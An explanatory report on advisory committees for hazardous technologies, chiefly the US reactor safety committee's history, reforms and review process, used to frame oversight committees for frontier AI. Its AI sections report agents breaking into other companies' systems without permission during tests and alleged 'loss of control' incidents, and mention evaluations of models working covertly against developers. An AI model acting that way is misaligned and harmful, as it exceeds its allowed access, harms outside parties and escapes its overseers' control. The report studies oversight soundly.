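# Advisory committees for reviewing frontier AI systems: purpose, subcommittees and accountability

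## What a safety advisory committee is, and why AI companies and governments are forming them

A safety advisory committee is a standing group of experts, most of them part-time, who review a hazardous technology and advise whoever decides whether it may go ahead. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one for reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes difficult drug applications to panels of outside specialists. Similar boards monitor NASA's spaceflight and the government's nuclear weapons sites. The members, who have no power to issue licences, read the evidence, question the people who produced it and write an opinion.

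AI companies and governments have recently begun to set up bodies with similar names but different powers. Some consist of employees who advise a chief executive, some of company directors who can give orders, and some of outside scientists with no formal power. The quickest way to see what any of them can do is to follow a single decision and note who does which job.

### One decision, four jobs

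Suppose a power company wants to run a new reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates reactors by writing safety rules that all of them must meet, and it can penalise operators who break the rules. The company submits its design, and the commission's staff check it. The advisory committee reads the design and the staff's findings, then advises the commission. The commission decides whether to grant the licence. Once the plant is running, inspectors audit it by checking that the equipment and procedures match what the company promised.

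A new drug goes through much the same process, with different people involved, but an AI model (the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT) does not.

| Job | Reactor (US) | Drug (US) | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | FDA | Some laws; otherwise the developer's own published rules |
| Advising | Reactor safety committee | FDA advisory committee | In-house safety group, or experts the developer invites |
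| Deciding | The commission | FDA officials | The developer's executives or board |
| Auditing | Commission inspectors | FDA inspectors | Outside evaluators, with access the developer grants |

The last column lists the developer in every row. Business Standard's *US AI accord* makes the same complaint about testing, saying that when AI companies run their own evaluations, the developer can end up as both the creator and the primary assessor of its technology. This changes a committee's job considerably, because the reactor committee advises a commission that doesn't sell reactors, while a committee inside an AI company advises the developer whose system is under review. If the reactor committee does poor work, the commission's staff and the commissioners still review the design before it can affect the public. If a committee at an AI company does poor work, there may be no further review.

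Advising and auditing are easy to confuse because both involve outsiders looking at evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an example of auditing, in which OpenAI has made agreements with four independent evaluators. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether the existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what it should) and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. According to OpenAI, the evaluators can get model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers, as each evaluation requires.

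These are questions about how a system or a safeguard performs, and an evaluator with enough access can answer them. Suppose an evaluator finds that a safeguard catches nine in ten attempts. Whether that is good enough to release the model is a judgment that depends on what the missed attempt could do, what other protections exist, and how much risk anyone is entitled to impose on the public. An advisory committee exists to give an opinion on that question. The committee should read the evaluator's finding along with other evidence, but neither the evaluator nor the committee decides whether to release the model.

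### Who answers when the advice was wrong

If an official follows expert advice and things go badly, the official can blame the experts and the experts can reply that they only advised, so nobody answers for the decision. The remedy in nuclear safety is to name in advance the person or body that must answer for a decision, whatever advice they took.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the United Nations-linked body that sets nuclear safety standards. *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016), usually known as GSR Part 1, is its current standard on how governments should set up nuclear regulators. It requires a regulator to obtain expert advice where needed, but the regulator keeps its assigned responsibilities when it does so.

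Because the IAEA's requirement makes a regulator answer for its own decision, the regulator has to understand the committee's advice well enough to reject it, and so still needs competent staff. Committee members can also be blunt, since a harsh letter from them does not by itself shut a plant. But people who carry no responsibility for the outcome may grow careless or too cautious, and the requirement does nothing about that. The requirement applies to regulators, and extending it to a company that takes advice on its own product means arguing by analogy. That argument is fairly easy to make, because the company has, if anything, a stronger motive to shift responsibility to its advisers.

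### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

US law contains the same principle, along with the fullest working rules that any government committee in this account must follow. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* recounts, some existing committees seemed duplicative, inefficient and badly overseen. The Act is now codified in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2024). Unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, committees may only advise, and the President or a federal officer must make the decision. A committee cannot meet until its charter is filed, stating its objectives and scope, its duties, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet. Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work to be done. Most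 committees expire after two years unless renewed. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Federal Advisory Committee Act* notes that the Act contains no conflict-of-interest rules for members. Those rules come from general federal ethics law, which treats many members as a special class of government employee.

The rules on meetings are stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) normally requires the agency to announce a meeting at least seven days ahead, and the public may attend and file written statements. An agency head can close all or part of a meeting, but only on listed legal grounds and with written reasons. Even a closed meeting needs detailed minutes, which the chair must certify within 90 days, and the public can inspect the committee's papers, with some exemptions. A designated federal officer, an employee whom the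 agency head picks, must call or approve every meeting and stay for all of it. That officer also approves the agenda of most committees and can adjourn a meeting in the public interest. The agency therefore has a good deal of control over the people advising it, particularly as whoever appointed the members can generally remove them at will. Open meetings are a check on this control, because the agency will usually have to end a discussion in public.

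None of this binds a committee that a private company creates and runs for itself, because the regulations exclude committees that non-federal bodies set up, so long as the executive branch does not manage or control them. An AI company can therefore choose whether to adopt a charter, minutes or balanced membership. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but that he did not explain how it would work. The Act would ordinarily apply if that committee brought in outside experts to give collective advice, but not if it consisted wholly of full-time federal officials or mainly carried out government decisions.

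### Three questions to ask of any committee

Committees differ in dozens of details, but most of the differences that affect safety come under three questions.

A purpose such as "advise on safety" means little until someone decides which matters must go to the committee, and when. Referral, meaning sending a matter to the committee, may be compulsory or discretionary. If it is discretionary, the person with the most to lose from a review may also decide whether one happens. Timing matters as much. A committee that first sees a design after the money is spent can still object, but everyone involved will know how much of that money would be wasted if the objection were accepted.

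Part-time experts cannot all read everything, so a committee usually has a smaller group, called a subcommittee, gather and sort the evidence. This is sensible but slightly risky, since the full committee may come to approve whatever the subcommittee recommends. US federal regulations appear to address this risk. A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee is generally exempt from the requirements of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including open meetings. But if the parent committee will adopt the subcommittee's advice without further deliberation, the subcommittee must follow the public meeting rules itself. A company committee that meets in private could apply a similar test by checking whether its full membership debated the subcommittee's advice before adopting it.

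Accountability for a decision depends partly on who is assigned responsibility for it, as already described, and partly on whether the decision-maker has to reply to the committee's advice. The Act requires a reply only in limited circumstances. When a committee that advises the President submits a public report, the President or a delegate has a year to tell Congress what the government will do about the recommendations, or why it will do nothing. The Act has no matching provision for committees that advise agencies. A year is also a long wait in AI, since a company may have replaced the model under discussion before the reply arrives.

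Practice can depart from the formal answers to these questions, especially on reporting lines, without anyone rewriting a charter. In November 2026, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the US government's centre for AI safety, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story raised concerns about the centre's independence.

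### Frontier AI, and why the question is pressing now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many writers also include danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), for example, describes frontier AI as highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities. The large developers publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking, and which safeguards to apply if tests find them. The release decision is the decision to make a model available outside the company. Staff may already be using the model for their own work before then, sometimes for months, which is called internal deployment.

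In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, models equipped to act on computers over many steps with little supervision, had broken into other companies' systems without permission during tests. The best known case was the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ITPro reports that a wave of similar admissions followed. California then sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents that he alleges showed a "loss of control". In late September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits each to oversight by an independent committee of its board. They aim to have those committees meet by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

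The incidents matter for deciding a committee's purpose because the agents escaped during testing, when a committee that met only to consider release decisions would have had nothing on its agenda. Reactor reviews have no close equivalent to this problem, because a design on paper cannot act during the review.

The accord also only partly settles who is accountable for safety. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories as declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That makes the company responsible rather than its auditors, which agrees with the IAEA's principle. But it leaves open who within the company is responsible. The chief executive, the board committee and the head of the safety team could each say, in good faith, that the decision belonged to one of the others.

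People disagree about how much reactors and medicines can teach us about AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The criticisms she found are familiar ones, that AI has uses across the whole economy, is digital and hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably, and that experts disagree about its risks. She argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This seems right for committees. An AI company shouldn't expect to copy the reactor committee's rules unchanged, but the places where they don't fit show what an AI committee would have to invent.

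Older industries offer some encouragement for bodies without legal force. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that industry-run groups had been key to improving safety. They think AI companies could achieve something similar. However, both industries also had regulators with the power to ground an aircraft or shut a plant, and two of the paper's seven recommendations are for national regulators. The success of those groups is therefore weaker evidence of what voluntary bodies can do where the company itself makes the final decision.

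## The US reactor safety committee: purpose, mandate and what must be sent to it

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It cannot block a licence, but since 1957 the law has required that every application for a commercial power reactor be sent to it and that its opinion be made public. That law resulted from a dispute over a reactor near Detroit, and people in Washington are now arguing about how much of it to keep.

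### The Fermi reactor and the withheld report

In June 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. Teller reportedly described it as "about as popular—and as necessary—as a traffic cop". According to the NRC's *ACRS History*, the AEC added a second committee in 1950 to study reactor locations, found that the two committees' work had become hard to separate, and merged them in 1953 under the present name. No statute protected the committee, and the AEC decided who could read its reports.

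This control over the reports caused trouble in 1956. *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023), by Hossein Nourbakhsh in Nuclear News, recounts the episode, drawing on the work of NRC historians J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build Fermi-1, a fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid metal, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was far more complex than those in earlier applications. The committee concluded that there was too little information to be confident the reactor could run without endangering the public. It also doubted that the company could settle the safety questions on schedule, and urged the AEC to do more experiments with fast breeders.

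The AEC was more optimistic than the safety committee. Because the company had agreed to run tests on the questions the committee had raised, the AEC issued a "conditional" construction permit, which required the company to resolve the uncertainties before it could get an operating licence. A reasonable regulator might have done the same, but the AEC's handling of the committee's report is harder to defend. The law required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress, "fully and currently informed", but the AEC had not told the Joint Committee about the reservations. It then offered the Joint Committee a copy of the report only on condition of confidentiality, and refused to give one to the state of Michigan. Meanwhile, the AEC's chairman was planning to attend the groundbreaking for the reactor while his agency was still evaluating it.

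The Joint Committee responded with a 1957 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, part of the Price-Anderson law. The amendment made the reactor safety committee permanent by statute, made its reports on licensing cases public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC could still reject the committee's advice. When the NRC replaced the AEC as regulator under a 1974 act of Congress, the committee moved to the NRC with its duties unchanged.

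### What sections 29 and 182b require

Two sections of the Atomic Energy Act govern the committee. Section 29, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2039*, lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoint up to fifteen members for four-year terms. It sets no minimum number of members and no limit on reappointment. The members choose their own chairman. The committee "shall review" the safety studies and licence applications referred to it, and "shall advise" the Commission on the hazards of "proposed or existing" reactors and on proposed safety standards. It also performs any other duties the Commission requests.

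Section 182b sets out which applications the committee must see. The section, which *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) quotes in full, sorts applications as follows.

| Application | Does the committee review it? |
|---|---|
| Construction permit or operating licence for a commercial power reactor | Always |
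| Construction permit or operating licence for a testing facility | Always |
| Other applications for medical or research reactors | Only if the Commission refers it |
| Amendment to an existing permit or licence | Only if the Commission refers it |

The committee must submit a report on every application it reviews. The report becomes part of the application's record, and the public can read it except where security classification prevents this. The list does not include licence renewals, which the committee came to review because the NRC's own rules called for it. Neither section requires the Commission to follow the committee's advice or respond to it.

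### Why referral and publication matter more than a veto

Congress found that the AEC had disregarded its experts' advice about the Fermi reactor, but it did not give the experts a veto. The AEC had consulted the committee, and the committee had stated its doubts clearly. The problem was that almost nobody outside the AEC could read them.

Section 182b requires the regulator both to seek the committee's advice and to make it public. Either requirement would be weak without the other. If the regulator only had to seek advice, it could hide the answer, as the AEC did with the Fermi reactor. A regulator that published every report but chose the topics could send the committee the easy cases and keep back the ones likely to embarrass it.

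A veto would have split responsibility for each licence between the Commission and its part-time advisers. It would also have given the Commission, which appoints the members, a strong reason to choose people unlikely to use the veto.

The committee raised many useful objections without opposing construction. When it reviewed the Dresden-2 reactor in Illinois, members worried about the strength of reactor pressure vessels, but they supported construction and wrote a separate report on pressure vessels in general. In 1966, while the committee was pressing for better emergency cooling, General Electric proposed a second system for flooding the core at Dresden-3, and Westinghouse added new cooling equipment to its designs later that year. A power to approve or reject reactors would have been a clumsy way to get these results.

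Fermi is the strongest case for a veto. A veto would have stopped construction until the evidence was in, whereas publishing the committee's report would only have made the permit embarrassing. Anyone who thinks the AEC was wrong to issue the permit has good reason to prefer a veto. Publication also depends on readers who can act on the report, such as Congress, a state government or opponents at a public hearing. An AI company whose committee reports only to its executives has none of these readers, so it gets much less from mandatory referral than the NRC does.

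There is some evidence that the committee's public letters already come close to a veto in practice. One interviewee told Emche and colleagues that the NRC's staff usually defer to the committee instead of standing by their own analysis. If this single account is right, the committee has real influence, but it is also making decisions for which it is not accountable.

### The complaints about cost, delay and low-value reviews

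By the 2020s, the committee's critics mostly questioned whether it still needed to see everything. Emche and colleagues make the fullest case for this criticism in a report for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors as a response to climate change. They spent over 100 hours interviewing more than 35 people, including current and former committee members, former NRC commissioners and staff, and others with a stake in the committee's work. Two of the five authors worked at the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman.

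They first argue that the committee's job has changed since 1957, when almost every reactor was new in some way and the AEC's staff had little experience. The US has since licensed over 100 reactors cooled by ordinary water, and some NRC staff may know those designs as well as the committee does. The law still requires the committee to review every application, including one for another copy of a design it has already examined.

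Complaints about cost cover both the committee's own time and the staff time spent preparing for its meetings. Emche and colleagues put the cost of the committee's time at roughly $5 million to $5.5 million, which the NRC recovers through the industry's annual fees. NRC staff also bill applicants directly for their preparation time, which can be considerable because they sometimes hold several rehearsals for one meeting. Some members, particularly academics, had a reputation for questioning staff as if examining a doctoral thesis, and others pursued points out of personal curiosity.

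Interviewees blamed both the NRC staff and the committee for delays. Staff are supposed to send documents four weeks before a meeting but often miss the deadline, and the committee's calendar is so full that a missed meeting can set a review back by several months. The study also found duplication, with the same people hearing much of the same material at both subcommittee and full committee meetings. Between seven and nine of the committee's members attended each of seven subcommittee meetings between August and October 2022, and eight attended the full committee's October meeting.

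This is good evidence that people were frustrated, but weaker evidence of how large the problem is. The report does not measure how many weeks or dollars the committee adds to a typical application, and it rarely counts how many interviewees made a given complaint. The complaints also call for different remedies. Congress can pay the bills that applicants resent, as the report recommends, and staff who send documents late can send them earlier. The repetitive reviews are the strongest reason to change what goes to the committee. To address them, the report recommends that Congress drop the requirement to review every application and confine the committee to novel and safety-significant issues "at the direction of the Commission".

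They did not want to abolish the committee. Their interviewees overwhelmingly thought it could be valuable, and several praised its work on new regulatory questions, such as whether advanced reactors need smaller emergency planning zones. Some were less impressed by its work on digital control systems, where they thought it had helped hold the industry back. The paper adds in a footnote, without naming any countries, that none of the NRC's peer regulators has an equivalent committee.

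### What the defenders say

In Nuclear News, Nourbakhsh credits the committee with being the first to call for studies of control rods being thrown out of a reactor. It did so in its 1964 review of Connecticut Yankee, and this led to changes in the design of large reactors. In 1966 it pressed the AEC to study emergency planning, and the AEC eventually added an appendix on the subject to its regulations. Nourbakhsh also credits the committee with being the first to recognise that, at operating plants, enlarging the screens that catch debris after an accident could let more fibre through to the equipment behind them. He argues that a committee with expertise across many fields will be essential again as the NRC reviews designs unlike today's reactors.

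The article is sympathetic to the committee and barely covers its mistakes. It also cannot show that the NRC's staff would have missed these problems. But the examples are relevant to whether anyone can pick out the important reviews in advance.

In 1964 the committee considered a reactor at Malibu, west of Los Angeles, with the same power rating as Connecticut Yankee. It raised the danger of a tsunami after a large earthquake, which no previous review had done, and asked for the emergency power supply to be waterproof and high enough to stay dry. Opponents later defeated the project, and its earthquake design was one of the main points in dispute. Someone screening applications for new reactor technology could easily have passed over Malibu, because the problem was the site. Emche and colleagues would let the committee look at some unusual site problems but see no need for it to review the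 siting of every new reactor. The debris screens are a more awkward case for them, because the problem arose in ordinary plants that were already running.

The committee could read every application but spend only a day on most of them, rather than examining every copy of an approved design in the same depth. It was already skipping some low-risk requests, such as power increases of less than 7 percent, before anyone ordered it to do less. The disagreement is about whether the committee or the Commission should decide which applications to examine more closely.

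### Executive Order 14300 and the choice of topics

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 to reform the NRC. Section 4(b) directs the agency to reduce the committee to the minimum personnel and functions it needs to meet its statutory obligations. The committee's reviews of permits and licences must focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

A president cannot repeal section 182b by executive order, so the committee still receives applications for new reactors. PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Slimmed-Down Nuclear Plant Safety Review* lists a review of the construction permit for the Kemmerer plant in November 2025, and PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Schedules June Review Meeting* (2026) lists a review of one of the Clinch River construction plans in June 2026. The order affects how much of each application the members may examine and whether they may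 review anything else.

According to NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, a web page dated March 2026, the statutory minimum is to review new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards, and the Commission decides whether to refer anything else. That is a narrow reading, because Section 29 covers existing and proposed reactors in the same clause, under the same "shall advise". The NRC could reply that the Commission, as the recipient of the advice, may decide when it wants it. Still, the more natural reading is that the minimum also includes hazards at existing reactors, and the debris screens suggest why that might matter.

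The change is clearest in the committee's own rules. The table compares the 2012, 2021 and 2026 versions of ACRS's *Bylaws*. The members approved the 2026 version in March of that year.

| | 2012 and 2021 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the advice | The Commission and Congress | The Commission |
| Where topics come from | Any source, including "self-generation" | New reactors and proposed standards; other duties when the Commission directs |
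| What a member can do if the others will not take up a safety concern | Write an individual report, which other members may sign | Send personal views, without using committee resources for the technical content |

The NRC also narrowed its public description of the committee. In April 2025, the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* still said that the committee could review specific safety matters "on its own initiative" and would report on the agency's research programme. By August, three months after the order, the NRC had removed both statements.

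Dropping Congress from the bylaws is arguably less serious than it looks, because Section 29 mentions advice only to the Commission and members of Congress can read the published reports. Losing the power to choose topics matters more, because the committee won't report on a concern that never becomes a topic. An individual committee member can still write to the Commission, but will have to do the technical work alone, with the limited hours of a part-time expert.

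### Membership, the November 2026 rule and the bill in Congress

The order has so far changed the committee's work more than its size. The committee had ten members in early 2023, and the transcript of ACRS's *737th Meeting* (2026) lists nine present in July 2026. The NRC (2026) announced a new member in January of that year, and in May a notice in the Federal Register (2026) invited candidates for another seat.

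On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a rule to put the committee's narrower role into its regulations. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that the rule will take effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by December 17. The rule sets a minimum of seven members, ends the requirement to refer licence renewals to the committee, and stops the committee's reviews of NRC safety research, which took place every three years. Emche and colleagues record that in 2019 several commissioners singled out research reviews as an important part of the committee's work.

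The rule also removes the Commission's duty to respond when the committee recommends that it start writing a new regulation. The Commission had 90 days to respond, and this was one of the few cases in which it had to answer the committee.

The committee's reviews would exclude certain subjects, including physical security and emergency preparedness beyond the site boundary, because the NRC considers them unrelated or only tangential to a facility's safety. The exclusion of emergency preparedness is hard to reconcile with the committee's history. The committee pushed the AEC to act on emergency planning in 1966, and even people who wanted a narrower committee praised its recent work on the subject.

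The NRC expects the rule to save only about $354,000 to $390,000 a year, depending on the discount rate, with no measurable savings from the new minimum membership. A stronger argument for the rule is that it frees scarce expert time for unfamiliar designs. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, describing the rule as "reflective of our mission". His support is some evidence in the rule's favor, but the quotation comes from an announcement by the agency that appoints him.

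Under the rule, the committee would still review every application for a new commercial reactor, but a bill in Congress could end that. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would have the committee review an application only "if the Commission specifically requests". The members could propose other topics but could not work on them without a request. Their reports would remain public. According to the American Nuclear Society, the House has since passed the bill, and the Senate has not yet acted on it.

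If the final law keeps those terms, the NRC will be unable to hide a report as the AEC did in 1956, but it will be able to avoid one by not requesting it. The bill as introduced would also let the Commission name the committee's chair. Some people interviewed by Emche and colleagues worried about a former NRC chairman who, they said, had used undue influence and coercion to direct the committee's views. A future chairman with the support of a Commission majority could lawfully steer the committee by choosing who leads it and what it may review.

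## The US reactor safety committee: subcommittees, meetings and written advice

The law requires the reactor safety committee to report on every application for a new commercial reactor but doesn't specify how. Its part-time members work mostly from the committee's own bylaws and guidance. One recent application, for a reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, went through nearly every step of the committee's process. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, wants to build a BWRX-300 there. This is a 300-megawatt boiling water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi that uses natural circulation instead of pumps to move water through the core. The dates below come from the committee's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026), the letter that ended the review.

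| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2020 to March 2021 | The committee writes letters on three early technical reports about the design |
| May 20, 2025 | TVA submits its preliminary safety analysis |
| August 20, 2025 | First subcommittee meeting |
| December 29, 2025 | NRC staff issue their safety evaluation |
| April 7, 2026 | Second subcommittee meeting |
| June 3–4, 2026 | The full committee finishes its review |
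| June 20, 2026 | The committee's letter goes to the NRC's chairman |

### The lead member and the early reports

One member takes the lead on each new design. In guidance for its members, ACRS (2024) describes two plans that help the lead member know what documents to expect. The applicant usually gives the NRC a regulatory engagement plan, which lists the documents it intends to submit and when. An engineer on the committee's staff uses this to draw up a committee engagement plan, a spreadsheet with a best guess at the date of each document and a note of whether the members will review it. The dates aren't binding on the committee. If the applicant's plan is vague or keeps changing, that suggests the design isn't ready.

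The most important entries are topical reports. In each, a designer explains one method or feature, such as how it will test a new fuel, and asks the NRC's staff to approve it, often before applying to build anything. The committee reads some of these reports early because everyone loses time if members first object after the staff have approved a method and a whole safety analysis depends on it.

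In May, ACRS (2026) issued newer guidance that orders the reports by how much of the design a reviewer needs to know. The basic safety criteria for the plant come first. Members should read the reports on fuel and on radioactive releases together, because each depends on the other. Reports on control systems can wait for the safety analysis. Some questions stay open whatever the order. Many new designs rely on several barriers working together to contain radioactive material, and members can't finish judging those barriers until they know which accidents the plant might have.

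Under the 2024 guidance, members were to assume they would review every topical report in the applicant's plan unless the lead member later decided otherwise. The current version has them pick out the novel reports and leave the rest to the staff, particularly where a designer follows a method that the NRC already accepts. The committee has also changed how it chooses what to review. In the transcript of the NRC's June 5 *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, recalled that when he joined five or six years earlier, every member read each document to decide whether the committee needed to review it. Now one expert reads it and makes a recommendation, and the members can deal with five or six such documents in a meeting.

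This saves time, but a member who might have noticed a problem outside the expert's field may never open the document. There is some record of the choices. After the July meeting, the committee's executive director, Bailey, told the NRC's executive director which topical reports and guidance documents the members had considered (*July 2026 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) Full Committee Meeting*, 2026).

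At Clinch River the early letters covered the reactor's isolation valves and pressure relief, its control of the nuclear reaction, and its containment. The committee credited early reports with making the later review efficient. But a schedule can evidently override the preference for reviewing methods early. The report that mattered most to the overall safety argument, GE Vernova Hitachi's "Safety Strategy", was not ready in time. The NRC's staff decided that they could evaluate the construction permit without it, and were still reviewing it when the committee wrote its letter.

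It also does little good when the report lacks detail. Dave Petti, the committee's vice chairman, complained to the commissioners about reports that amount to "a plan for a plan". The staff then have to attach a long list of conditions to their approval, and the members still have to read the whole report.

### From ten subcommittees to three

Until recently the committee divided its work by both reactor design and subject. ACRS (2025) set out this arrangement in January 2025, when the committee had eleven members.

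| Group | Work |
|---|---|
| Design-centred reviews | One new reactor design at a time, each with its own lead; all members take part |
| Accident analysis | How accidents unfold, and the computer codes that model them |
| Digital control and electrical systems | Control electronics, cyber security, possible uses of AI in plants |
| Fuels, materials and structures | New fuels, ageing metal and concrete, earthquake effects |
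| Human factors, reliability and risk | Operators, control rooms, estimates of accident probability |
| Plant operations | Operating events, licence renewals, radioactive waste |
| Rules and policy | Proposed regulations and guidance |
| Safety research | The review of NRC research every three years; all members take part |
| Planning and procedures | Priorities, schedules, recruitment |

The six groups between accident analysis and rules and policy were the core technical subcommittees. To keep the workload manageable, ACRS (2024) had set two targets the previous April. Each member would sit on fewer than four subcommittees, not counting the design and research reviews, and each subcommittee would have fewer than six members. At that point four of the six technical subcommittees had six members, counting seats for newcomers. By January 2025 only two did, though two members still sat on four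 subcommittees each. Whether or not anyone intended it, the size limit also helped prevent a subcommittee from settling a question before the full committee met, since six of the eleven members are a majority.

The committee has since replaced this structure. Halnon told the commissioners that it now has three subcommittees, each with a chairman but no fixed members. The chairman picks whichever experts a topic needs. Under the old system, Halnon said, members felt they had to attend every meeting of their subcommittees. Reviews of reactor applications are still "all hands on deck", because they need everyone from the earthquake specialist to the fuel specialist.

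Under the March 2026 ACRS bylaws, a subcommittee may prepare material and recommend a course of action, but its statements are not committee positions. The full committee must deliberate on a subcommittee's work before any recommendation goes to the NRC. Any two members make a quorum for a subcommittee, and no member can act as a subcommittee alone.

The rules would therefore allow two people to hold the only detailed hearing on a subject. For reactor applications, the more likely problem is that nearly everyone attends both the subcommittee and full committee meetings, as Emche and colleagues found in 2022. This leaves little risk that the full committee will approve evidence it hasn't heard, but few of its members see the question for the first time. That seems acceptable for such a small committee, since keeping experts out of the first meeting so they come fresh to the second would waste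 their expertise.

### What happens at a subcommittee meeting

Before a meeting, the committee's staff ask the NRC's staff whether they need a letter from the committee. The chairman opens with the main safety issues and during the discussion points out where information is missing or uncertain. Members of the public may comment at the end. The chairman then polls the members before deciding what to recommend to the full committee, including whether to write a letter. The law requires a report on a construction permit, but for topical reports, guidance and draft rules the committee can choose not to write one.

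The members used to take an application chapter by chapter, and each wrote the lead member a memo on their assigned chapters. They generally waited for the staff to finish its evaluation, so the committee's review added time at the end. Douglas Weaver, a commissioner who had worked both on the NRC's staff and in industry, said people saw the review as "running the gauntlet".

The members now begin their review as soon as the NRC accepts an application. They first ask how the design controls the reaction, removes heat and holds in radioactive material, which are the functions that keep any reactor safe. They also list the plant's new features and examine those in more depth. At Clinch River, the first subcommittee meeting took place four months before the date on the staff's evaluation.

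The second Clinch River meeting shows what questioning can produce. The reactor has no safety valves to relieve excess pressure. Instead, an isolation condenser with three separate loops relieves the pressure and also removes heat after a shutdown. Steam flows to pools of water, condenses and returns to the reactor. The committee considered what would happen if all three loops failed together. It thought this highly unlikely, partly because a physical interlock would prevent anyone from shutting off more than one loop. But it pointed out that an interaction nobody had examined disabled all of a similar system at Fukushima's Unit 1.

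At the April meeting, TVA told the members that its application for an operating licence would describe how the plant copes if the entire condenser system fails. It also explained the interlock, a safety feature that the members could not have found in its written application, and said that its final safety analysis would describe it.

The newer approach takes far fewer meetings. Halnon, Petti and Harrington gave the commissioners these counts of meeting days in *Advancing Reactor Safety Reviews for the Future*.

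| Design | Year of final letter | Subcommittee | Full committee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale, first design | 2020 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Kairos Hermes | 2023 | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 2024 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| NuScale, second design | 2025 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| TerraPower Natrium, Kemmerer | 2025 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

These reviews are not directly comparable, because the two for NuScale covered approvals of a whole standard design, while the other three were for construction permits, which need less detail. The figures also don't measure whether the shorter reviews are as good. When Weaver asked how the committee measures its success, Halnon said that it looks first at whether letters are on schedule, and that attempts at other performance indicators had not worked well. He planned to have trained observers watch two or three months of meetings and compare what members did with what they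 had said they would do. This would be useful, but it would not count the hazards that a shorter review had missed.

### The delta review

The committee reviewed Hermes 2 in four meeting days because the design closely resembled Hermes. It calls this a "delta" review, which covers only what differs from a design it has already reviewed. Some applicants help by marking up the earlier safety analysis to show every change. In a letter on lessons from its recent reviews, ACRS (2026) praised both practices as efficient for small changes to a familiar design.

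Deciding what counts as a difference is hard. In its May guidance on repeat designs, the committee warns that similar reactors can have very different risks, because sites differ and owners adapt the plant. For example, some passive cooling systems draw air through chimneys, so wind speed affects how well they work. A company running its first reactor may also train its operators less well than one that already runs several. Under the guidance, members therefore ask whether the new site creates new kinds of accident, and whether its floods and earthquakes fall within what the original analysis assumed.

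With those questions, a delta review would probably catch a problem like the tsunami danger at Malibu in 1964, even for a design the committee knew well. It is much less likely to catch a flaw in the original design that the members missed the first time, because that flaw would be in text that nobody marked as changed. Experience at running plants might expose it, but the committee now advises on existing reactors only when the Commission asks.

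### Drafting and editing the letter

The lead member usually writes the first draft of a letter. Some members write it from the documents and meetings and then ask for comments, while others collect contributions first. Outside consultants may comment only at this stage, and a lead member who accepts a consultant's point "owns" it. Letters are usually 200 to 350 lines long, with the conclusions near the top. The most important ones, including those the law requires, go to the chairman of the Commission, and the rest to the NRC's executive director for operations.

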